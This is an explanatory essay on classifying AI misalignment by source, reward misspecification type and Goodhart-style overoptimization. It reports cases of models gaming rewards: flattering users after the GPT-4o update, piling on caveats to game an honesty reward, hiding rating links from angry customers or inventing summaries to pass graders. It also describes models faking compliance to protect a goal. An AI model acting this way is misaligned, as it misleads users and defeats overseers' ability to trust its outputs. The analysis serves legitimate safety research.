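The creature metaphors in ChatGPT are a commercial example that requires both labels. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. After GPT-5.4, they traced much of it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

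OpenAI then compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison, which the test requires, shows that the reward was at fault in the Nerdy answers. The personality's instructions called for playful language, but the published part doesn't mention creatures.

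However, OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. As creature words became more common in answers with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the first kind of answer to the second. In answers without the instructions, the fault was in what the model had learned, so the case also needs the inner label.

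This example fits only loosely, because a verbal tic is hardly a goal and OpenAI doesn't report how its other rewards scored creature words, only that the Nerdy reward stood out.

The habit then got into the training data. OpenAI reused model outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. A model that copies these examples scores well on the training objective, so the fault at this stage was again in the objective. GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

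OpenAI repaired each part of the problem separately. It retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins. Rogero describes the same feedback loop but classifies the case only as reward hacking. Someone relying on that label might correct the reward but leave the creature words in the training data.

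### Seven sources instead of two

*A misalignment taxonomy*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, divides the two faults further. It classifies the reasons for misalignment rather than the kinds of misaligned system, and several reasons can apply at once.

| Source | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precocious | Inner | Partway through training, the system has a wrong goal that extends beyond training, realizes this, and protects the goal, for instance by pretending to comply |
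| Perfect-correlate | Inner | The system learns to pursue something that matched the objective throughout training |
| Gradient | Inner | The updates that training makes are biased, and steer the system towards something other than the objective |
| Overfit | Inner | The system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goals do not, for ordinary reasons such as too few training examples |
| Underfit | Inner | The system doesn't follow the objective even in training, for instance because training was too short |
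| Capabilities-based | Outer | Training that rewards ability overrides the training meant to align the system |
| Volition-based | Outer | Grading fails to reward what the developers intended, for instance because graders make mistakes or lack time |

The finer categories are most useful when they need opposite repairs. The post recommends more training examples and perhaps a smaller model for overfit misalignment, and a larger model and longer training for underfit misalignment. Someone who knew only that a fault was "inner" could easily pick the wrong repair.

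Two of the categories complicate the test. In capabilities-based misalignment there are at least two training signals, and a behaviour may do well on one and badly on another, so it needs a separate score for each. The post's example of perfect-correlate misalignment is a system that pursues the output of a particular reward file rather than the rule the file was meant to implement. If the system later edits the file, the recorded reward is high but the original rule would give a low one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, which in effect scores the behaviour by the original rule. A record should give both the recorded reward and the score under the original rule.

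Commenters on the post disagreed about how to classify gradient misalignment. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model's parameters. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for any correct answer, but the code that turns rewards into adjustments gives long answers extra weight, and the model becomes long-winded. One commenter held that this kind of fault is definitely outer misalignment. The post's author agreed that the classification was not obvious, but had called it inner misalignment because it gives the system a reason to depart from the objective function.

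The author also objected more generally that if a biased update counts as a specification mistake, so does every inner fault, because any failure to generalize can be described as the developers' failure to specify a better training process. The author therefore preferred to ask whether the objective departs from what the developers intended or the system departs from the objective.

The published definitions support this worry. Shah, Irpan and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur when a specification is underspecified, meaning that several goals fit it equally well in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that underspecification often causes goal *misspecification*, the opposite category. One could also say that CoinRun's designers failed to specify what they wanted when they put every coin in the same place.

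But missing information doesn't explain every case. Shah, Varma and colleagues built a small world in which an agent earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained it on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. On runs of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, so the information it needed was available during training.

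The author's version is better for classifying incidents, because calling everything a failure to specify, though defensible, puts every case in one category. People can compute a score to check whether the system departed from the objective. In the long-winded model example, long correct answers score no higher than short ones, so the reward didn't favour them and the fault is inner. Whoever records the incident should note that the repair is still to the developers' code.

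### When nobody can compute the score

The test requires access to the training reward, which outsiders rarely have. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a conjecture that answers of this kind came from goal misgeneralization, in which the model had learned to be informative on harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers in training to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the reward was at fault.

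Shah, Varma and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that the ratings on such questions had been noisy, with some raters favouring the harmful answer and others not. They did not settle whether the reward or the learned goal had gone wrong. The transcript would look the same either way, so reading it more closely would not have helped.

Experiments can provide some evidence about what a model has learned. Rogero describes a 2026 study in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 model on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each preferred. They wanted to see what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. This makes it more plausible that such a model cheats because it has learned to seek a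 high score, but it doesn't settle whether the reward in any particular training task was wrong.

Once a system is in use, nothing is computing a reward, so even a developer with full records has to work out what reward the new behaviour would have received. If the reward was a piece of code, as in CoinRun, the developer can run it on the new behaviour. If it came from people, the developer can ask them, though they may never have agreed with each other. If it came from a reward model, the developer can run that too, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a learned model of the objective is underdetermined outside its training data. A high score might only mean that the reward model was wrong about something unfamiliar.

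Sometimes the training reward isn't enough to determine whether the learned goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. They report that it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant "lines" and not "yellow things", and the reward fit both goals because the target in training was always a yellow line.

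In such cases the entry for the source of the fault should read "unknown", with a note of what evidence would settle the question. The rest of the classification can continue, because the questions about target, pursuit and method depend on what the designers would have accepted.

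## Wrong target and the ways a reward can misstate the goal

When the training reward is at fault, the next step is to work out how it misstates the intended goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divided faulty rewards into three types, which they illustrated with road traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and penalizes acceleration because it burns fuel:

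r★ = −(a × commute time + b × acceleration)

- **Misweighting.** The proxy covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. Here it would have the same two terms, but with b too small.
- **Ontological error.** The proxy uses a different measure for the same concept. The city might judge congestion by average speed instead of commute time.
- **Scope error.** The proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. If the city monitors only its highways, it may push the congestion onto local streets.

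Each type suggests a different repair: new weights, a better measure, or wider measurement. Wrong weights are easiest to correct if the designers have kept them out of training. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) considers systems that make predictions that other people act on. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A hospital that later revises that ratio can change the threshold without retraining the system. This only works if people apply the threshold properly, and it helps little with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because the weights are usually part of its reward from the start.

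### The car that never merged

One of Pan and colleagues' simulations shows an ontological error. A trained policy controlled a car merging from a ramp onto a highway, and a standard model of human driving controlled the other cars. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and let the highway traffic pass.

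Some invented numbers show why this paid. If eleven cars all travel at 25 metres per second, their mean speed is 25. If one waits on the ramp and the other ten travel at 30, the mean is

(10 × 30 + 0) / 11 ≈ 27.3

The proxy, mean speed, has gone up, yet one driver never arrives. The average commute over 3 kilometres was originally 120 seconds. Ten drivers now take 100 seconds each, but even counting only the first hour of the eleventh driver's wait, the average is about 418 seconds. The mean commute keeps growing for as long as that car is stopped, while the car lowers the mean speed by no more than its own share.

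This is a wrong target by the working test, because a high mean speed achieved by permitted means would still be bad, and cars are allowed to stop on a ramp.

### Did the type of error predict harm?

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the true reward. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting. As capability increased, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

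| Type | Faulty rewards | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4: too little weight on acceleration, on lane changes, on health costs, and on smooth movement in Riverraid | 1 (lane changes) | 1 |
| Ontological | 4: speed for commute time, a pandemic reward without political cost, survival without shooting for game score, health risk for treatment cost | 3 (all but Riverraid) | 2 |
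| Scope | 1: speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

Ontological errors look more dangerous than misweighting, but the sample is far too small to tell. If the type of error made no difference and four of those eight rewards failed regardless, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 49% of the time.

The labels are also debatable. The pandemic reward counted public health and the economy but ignored political cost, which could equally be called misweighting with a weight of zero. The same could be said of the glucose reward, which counted the patient's health risk but ignored the price of insulin. If both are reclassified as misweighting, the true reward fell in three of six misweighting cases and one of two ontological ones, so the difference between the two types disappears.

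The count also depends on how the researchers increased capability. Making the networks bigger did no harm with the misweighted Riverraid reward, so the researchers list that reward as harmless. But training an agent on it for longer eventually lowered the agent's true score. In the traffic setting, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the pandemic setting, more testing for infections gave the agent better information and had a similar but slight effect.

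In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but people would have faced strict rules before they saw much sign of an outbreak. In the glucose simulation, the larger network reduced the risk of a dangerous episode by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. That is a failure for a patient who can't afford the treatment, though a doctor who cared only about the risk would prefer the larger network.

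The harmless ontological error was a reward for surviving in Riverraid while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. But the larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. A few agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing can hit it. Whether a wrong measure does harm depends on what the agent can do in that environment, which can't be inferred from the type of error.

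Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, with less than a 60% chance of ranking a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, compared with 50% for guessing. These were small agents in 2022 simulations, so the exact thresholds are weak evidence about current language models, but the difficulty of predicting a sudden shift from earlier trends is still a reason for caution.

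### Omitted variables and side effects

A reward can also omit something the designers care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over to save even a little time. Amodei and colleagues call this a negative side effect. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase if they think of it, but they would also need penalties for short-circuited sockets, damaged walls and everything else the robot might ruin.

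They considered general penalties for changing the environment instead, and found a difficulty with each:

- A penalty for any difference from the starting state would make the robot resist changes that other people make.
- A comparison with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop.
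- A penalty for having influence over the future depends on how one measures influence. By one standard measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for no more than any other button. The robot might even smash the vase to get rid of its own option to break it later.

Mathematically, an omission is a misweighting with a weight of zero. It should still be recorded separately because people find the two in different ways. Someone reading the reward function can see a weight that looks too low, but the function doesn't show which terms are missing.

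Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how much an omission can cost. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the reward mentions only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and the total value is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents as

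A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Suppose the system starts at the invented values A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, for a total of 16. The designers reward only A + B, which is easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with A and B at about 7.07 and C and D at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, although it may rise before it falls. The best possible total was 20, with every attribute at 5.

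Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the reward stays fixed and the optimization settles down, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. The resulting loss has no limit if the missing attributes can fall far enough and endless gains in one attribute can't make up for endless losses in another. They also showed that people can end up better off by regularly revising the reward as resources shift, which is a reason to keep maintaining it after launch. However, the model assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources, so it doesn't cover cases such as a robot that can walk around the vase without losing any reward and therefore has no incentive to break it.

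Designers can also reward the means to a goal as if it were part of the goal. A delivery robot with a full battery is in a good position to make deliveries, so its designers might give it some credit for being charged. The robot may then earn more by staying at the charger. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) defines this error precisely. Let r be the correct reward and V★ the value of being in a given situation, meaning the future reward available from it. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if, for some positive c and some constant k,

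c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V★

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. The paper constructs a simple environment in which even a small β leads to severe misalignment.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

All these errors raise the question of whether any proxy is safe to increase without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

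J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no switch does this, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This is safe as long as the robot either cleans or doesn't clean each room, because no choice with a higher proxy score has a lower true score. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic alone than the bedroom and kitchen together, even though the owner values the two rooms more.

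Slightly wrong weights can also be safe or unsafe. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2 (the kitchen), and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together (3 against 2.5), but the proxy still gives the two rooms a higher score (2 against 1).

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. In the earlier example, the owner values every room at 1 and the proxy ignores the kitchen. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both. The proxy therefore ranks the second robot higher, although the owner prefers the first.

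Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. Roughly, randomizing lets an agent trade one kind of reward for another in arbitrarily small amounts, so if two rewards weight anything even slightly differently, some trade will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds for the set of policies that score close to the maximum. For a finite set of policies, there is always some safe proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward without being constant, but designers still have to find it, and they may not be able to measure it.

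### Wrong by how much

By this standard, nearly every trained system has a wrong target, including the ones that work well. A label that applies so widely is little help in classifying failures, so it makes more sense to treat "wrong target" as a matter of degree.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any disagreement, including behaviour that would be excellent but scores badly on the proxy. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue this. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability doesn't tell us whether the resulting policy does good or harm. Skalse and colleagues suggest two looser tests. One ignores disagreements that reduce true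 reward by less than a set amount, and the other considers how many policies the proxy ranks wrongly and how likely training is to reach them.

The correlation between proxy and true reward is a poor test of whether a proxy misstates the goal. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy. In some settings it was clearly positive both early in training and when the proxy reward peaked, yet agents still sacrificed true reward. The correlation was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. A high correlation shows that the two rewards move together under the agent's current behavior, which training may change.

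The effect of a reward error also depends on how well the model performs when training starts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, but giving a bad answer a mediocre score can also do harm. Suppose a model's answers earn 0.3 on average at the start of training, a certain bad answer earns 0.6, and the best earns 1 (again, invented numbers). The proxy correctly ranks the best answer first, but training can stall around the bad answer because it scores higher than the model's average. If the model already averages 0.7, the bad answer scores below that average and this problem doesn't arise.

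A useful entry under "wrong target" records which behaviour the reward overvalues, how much worse that behaviour is for the designers, and how easily the system could have learned it.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how these types apply to a commercial language model. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and found that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

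OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update it examines added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

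Misweighting is the best-supported label, because the earlier mix of signals had kept the problem under control and the update changed the balance. An ontological error is also plausible, since a thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer rather than whether it helped. There is also a case for a scope error, because OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

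Each type of error needs a different repair. Reducing the weight of the new signal would address a weighting error. An ontological error calls for a measure of whether the advice was any good, and a scope error calls for feedback over a longer period. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which addresses the weights and the scope. But users can be satisfied for a long time with a model that flatters them, so this wouldn't fully correct an ontological error. OpenAI has not published the weights and called its assessment early. It also named other possible contributors, including changes to how the model used memory, so outsiders can't tell how much each error contributed.

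The intended goal is clear, because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The company missed the problem partly because its checks had the same weakness as the reward. It tried the new model on a small number of users, and its measures in such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model.

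### A reward for honesty

Anthropic had a similar problem with a reward meant to make a model more honest. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model kept gaming the reward by piling on disclaimers and caveats.

This looks like an ontological error. Honest answers often include caveats because they admit real uncertainty, but a model can also add caveats to an answer it has every reason to be sure of. If the reward gave credit for the caveats themselves, it was measuring the wrong thing. Anthropic hasn't published the reward, though, and it may have measured honesty reasonably well while nothing else in training penalized clutter. In that case, the fault was an omission. One way to tell would be to use only the honesty reward to score a plain, correct and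 justifiably confident answer with and without needless caveats. A higher score for the version with caveats would mean that the honesty measure itself was wrong.

The same three days of training produced another habit, which needs a different label. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic traced this to other training tasks whose prompts did include a reviewer, and described it as an undesirable generalization. Anthropic doesn't report whether the rewards on the tasks without a reviewer also favoured such notes. If they didn't, the fault on those tasks was in what the model had learned.

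Anthropic went back to an earlier version of the model that had neither habit, and changed the training environments to keep it from learning them. Without those changes, the same rewards and tasks could have taught the model the same habits again.

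## Excessive pursuit of an objective

Some objectives are acceptable until a system pursues them too hard. In training, developers may keep optimizing a proxy reward after it has stopped tracking what they want. In use, an agent may persist too long on one task, for instance by looking for a way around a restriction when it should have stopped and asked. These cases should be recorded separately because their remedies differ. Developers can address the first by stopping training earlier or improving the reward, while the second calls for a limit on the agent's time or attempts, or a clear point at which it should give up.

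### Four ways a measure fails under pressure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The general version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this effect. In the paper's basic model, a regulator wants some goal G but can see only a metric M, and accepts every case in which M is above a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimization pressure.

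- **Regressional.** The metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height goes with ability, but only loosely, so the tallest player is probably not the best.
- **Extremal.** Selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the damage at its top readings will be worse than earlier readings suggest.
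- **Causal.** The regulator intervenes and breaks the link between metric and goal. A teacher who changes the grades raises the metric, but nobody has learned any more.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody else, with different goals, exploits the metric. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras in order to kill them.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that these types often occur together. The adversarial type overlaps with the others by definition, because it depends on who acts, while the others depend on how the relationship between proxy and goal fails. When a teacher changes grades, for example, the failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator and adversarial if the teacher works under somebody else's rules.

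The other types can also be hard to tell apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers to illustrate two of them. Suppose longer answers are usually better, and a reward model learns to favour length. If length helps only up to a point, the reward model will overrate very long answers, which is an extremal failure. If good answers are long only because they contain more information, rewarding length may produce more words with no more information, which is a causal failure. One way to tell which failure has occurred is to pad ordinary answers without adding content and ask people whether the padding improved them. If it did not, the failure is at least partly causal.

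### Why the best scores are too good

The regressional case has a simple formula. Let the score be M = G + e, where the goal G and the error e are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. We want the expected value of G when the score is m. Start by finding a number k that leaves G − kM uncorrelated with M:

Cov(G − kM, M) = Var(G) − k × (Var(G) + Var(e)) = 0

k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

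G and M are jointly normal, so "uncorrelated" here also means "independent". Knowing the score therefore gives no information about G − kM, which averages zero, and the expected value of G is just km:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

If the true value and the error have equal variances, then on average half of any high score is error, so a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount to apply to each score. Both are correct, because the discount corrects the estimate but can't remove the noise. The discount can also change which option is best when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the goal has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 4 with an error variance of 1 predicts a true value of 2, but a score of 3 with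 an error variance of 0.25 predicts 2.4, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

If all the scores are equally noisy, the discount leaves their order unchanged. A score of 4 still predicts a better result than a score of 3, so choosing the lower one would make things worse. The designers were disappointed because they expected 4 and got 2. Pursuing the score less hard would not have helped, so this kind of failure doesn't pass the test for excessive pursuit.

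### When large errors are common

The formula depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the top scores can then be actively misleading.

Suppose that an option's score is its true value, which lies between 0 and 1, plus an error. Suppose also that errors above any given size average five-thirds of that size, as they do under one power law, and that only options scoring at least 10 are accepted. A worthless option, with a true value of 0, needs an error of at least 10. Such errors average 16.7, so its expected score if accepted is 16.7. The best possible option, with a true value of 1, needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 15, so its expected score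 if accepted is 16. Among accepted options, the worthless ones therefore score higher on average than the best ones.

This reverses when errors are normally distributed, because an option that needs a larger error to pass the threshold will usually pass it by less. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang used normal distributions for both the goal and the error, the correlation between them among the top scores fell towards zero, but extremely slowly.

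In the power-law example, tightening the selection first raises the expected true value and then lowers it back to the average for options chosen at random. This is a clear case of excess because moderate selection would have been better, but the loss is limited because the result is never much worse than not selecting at all. The loss can be far greater if the size of the error depends on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows for this dependence and defines four outcomes.

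| Outcome | What happens as selection on the score tightens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The score stops tracking the goal among the top options, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The example with normal errors, where a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2, is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong outcome, in which large errors occur mostly when the true value is low, so selecting for a high score in effect selects for a low true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any negative correlation between score and true value among the top scores, so the word needs a definition in each record where it appears.

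El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommender whose users come to prefer whatever it has shown them. The score used to choose between versions underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value, which most people would consider good. The version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the highest true value of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it is another case, after Pan and colleagues' simulations, in which a clear correlation did little to prevent a bad result.

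### How far to optimize a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models to predict the gold model's choices, then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far either method had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence has a simple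 formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The values of a and b depend on the method and on the proxy reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.1 for best-of-n, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.2d, so the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Beyond d = 10, the chosen answers are worse than the starting model's. These values are only for illustration, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt. The largest experiment used 60,000 answers per prompt, which gives a distance of about 3.2.

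Regressional error alone can't explain a falling curve, because under the normal model a higher proxy score always predicts a higher true score. Gao and colleagues think the decline, which b controls, was mostly extremal, meaning that optimization produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial type and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it. The models were GPT-3-era systems, so the curves are now mainly of historical interest. The curves are still the clearest example of excess in training, because a policy from the middle of the run was better than both the first and the last.

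A common remedy is to penalize the model for moving too far from its starting policy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from that policy, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful than it. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, so the result is more a warning about future rewards than a description of those models.

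How much optimization is safe also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log C, K)

where C is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds log C, further optimization brings no more real improvement and risks doing harm. They therefore recommend increasing K in line with log C, which is slow. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log C, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise it by only about 40%.

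The formula fitted the experimental results closely, although for the smallest proxies log C fitted about as well as the square root of log C. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy. The formula is therefore a better guide to how slowly the safe limit grows than to what the limit is for a particular commercial model.

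Developers can also keep collecting feedback and updating the reward model during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that this worked poorly for a reward model that learned only from an expert's numerical scores. Each update corrected the reward, but training overoptimized it again within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments worked better. In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly report that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round brings a smaller gain.

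### Using the curve to choose a label

Optimizing a flawed proxy doesn't always make the true result rise and then fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that is always 10 points too high. It is wrong about every answer but still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Other proxies can make the true result worse from the start, or worse at first and better later.

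If developers have kept earlier versions of a model, they may be able to distinguish excessive pursuit from a wrong target by scoring each version on a measure that training didn't use. If the scores improve and then decline, an earlier version may have been acceptable, and the failure fits the label of excessive pursuit. If the scores decline from the start, no amount of pursuit was safe, and the target was wrong. Testing many versions is useful because some agents in Pan and colleagues' simulations got suddenly worse at a certain size.

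A failure is harder to classify when optimization raises the measured score but leaves actual performance unchanged. Wahi describes a system that looked for defects and explained its findings to an AI judge. Automated changes to the system's prompt led it to use vocabulary the judge favoured, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Its precision in identifying defects did not change. Less optimization would have saved some effort but found no more defects, so the main fault was in what the judge rewarded. The case also shows that overoptimization doesn't require training, since only the prompt changed.

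### Does more pressure mean more gaming?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because "pressure" can mean more training, more thinking or more search. The evidence is strongest for training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In one of the eight test situations, a customer service agent could avoid bad ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. In another, a model had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing, and could make up a summary to satisfy the grader.

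In every pair, the second model gamed the tests more often, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10% to 17% would count as 70%. On average, gaming rose by 43% in the non-coding situations and by 301% in the coding ones. The training included many coding problems, which may explain the difference. But some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase probably reflects greater ability.

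*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models that share a base architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in their whole later training. The result supports the finding from the four pairs but doesn't show how much of the gap reinforcement learning caused.

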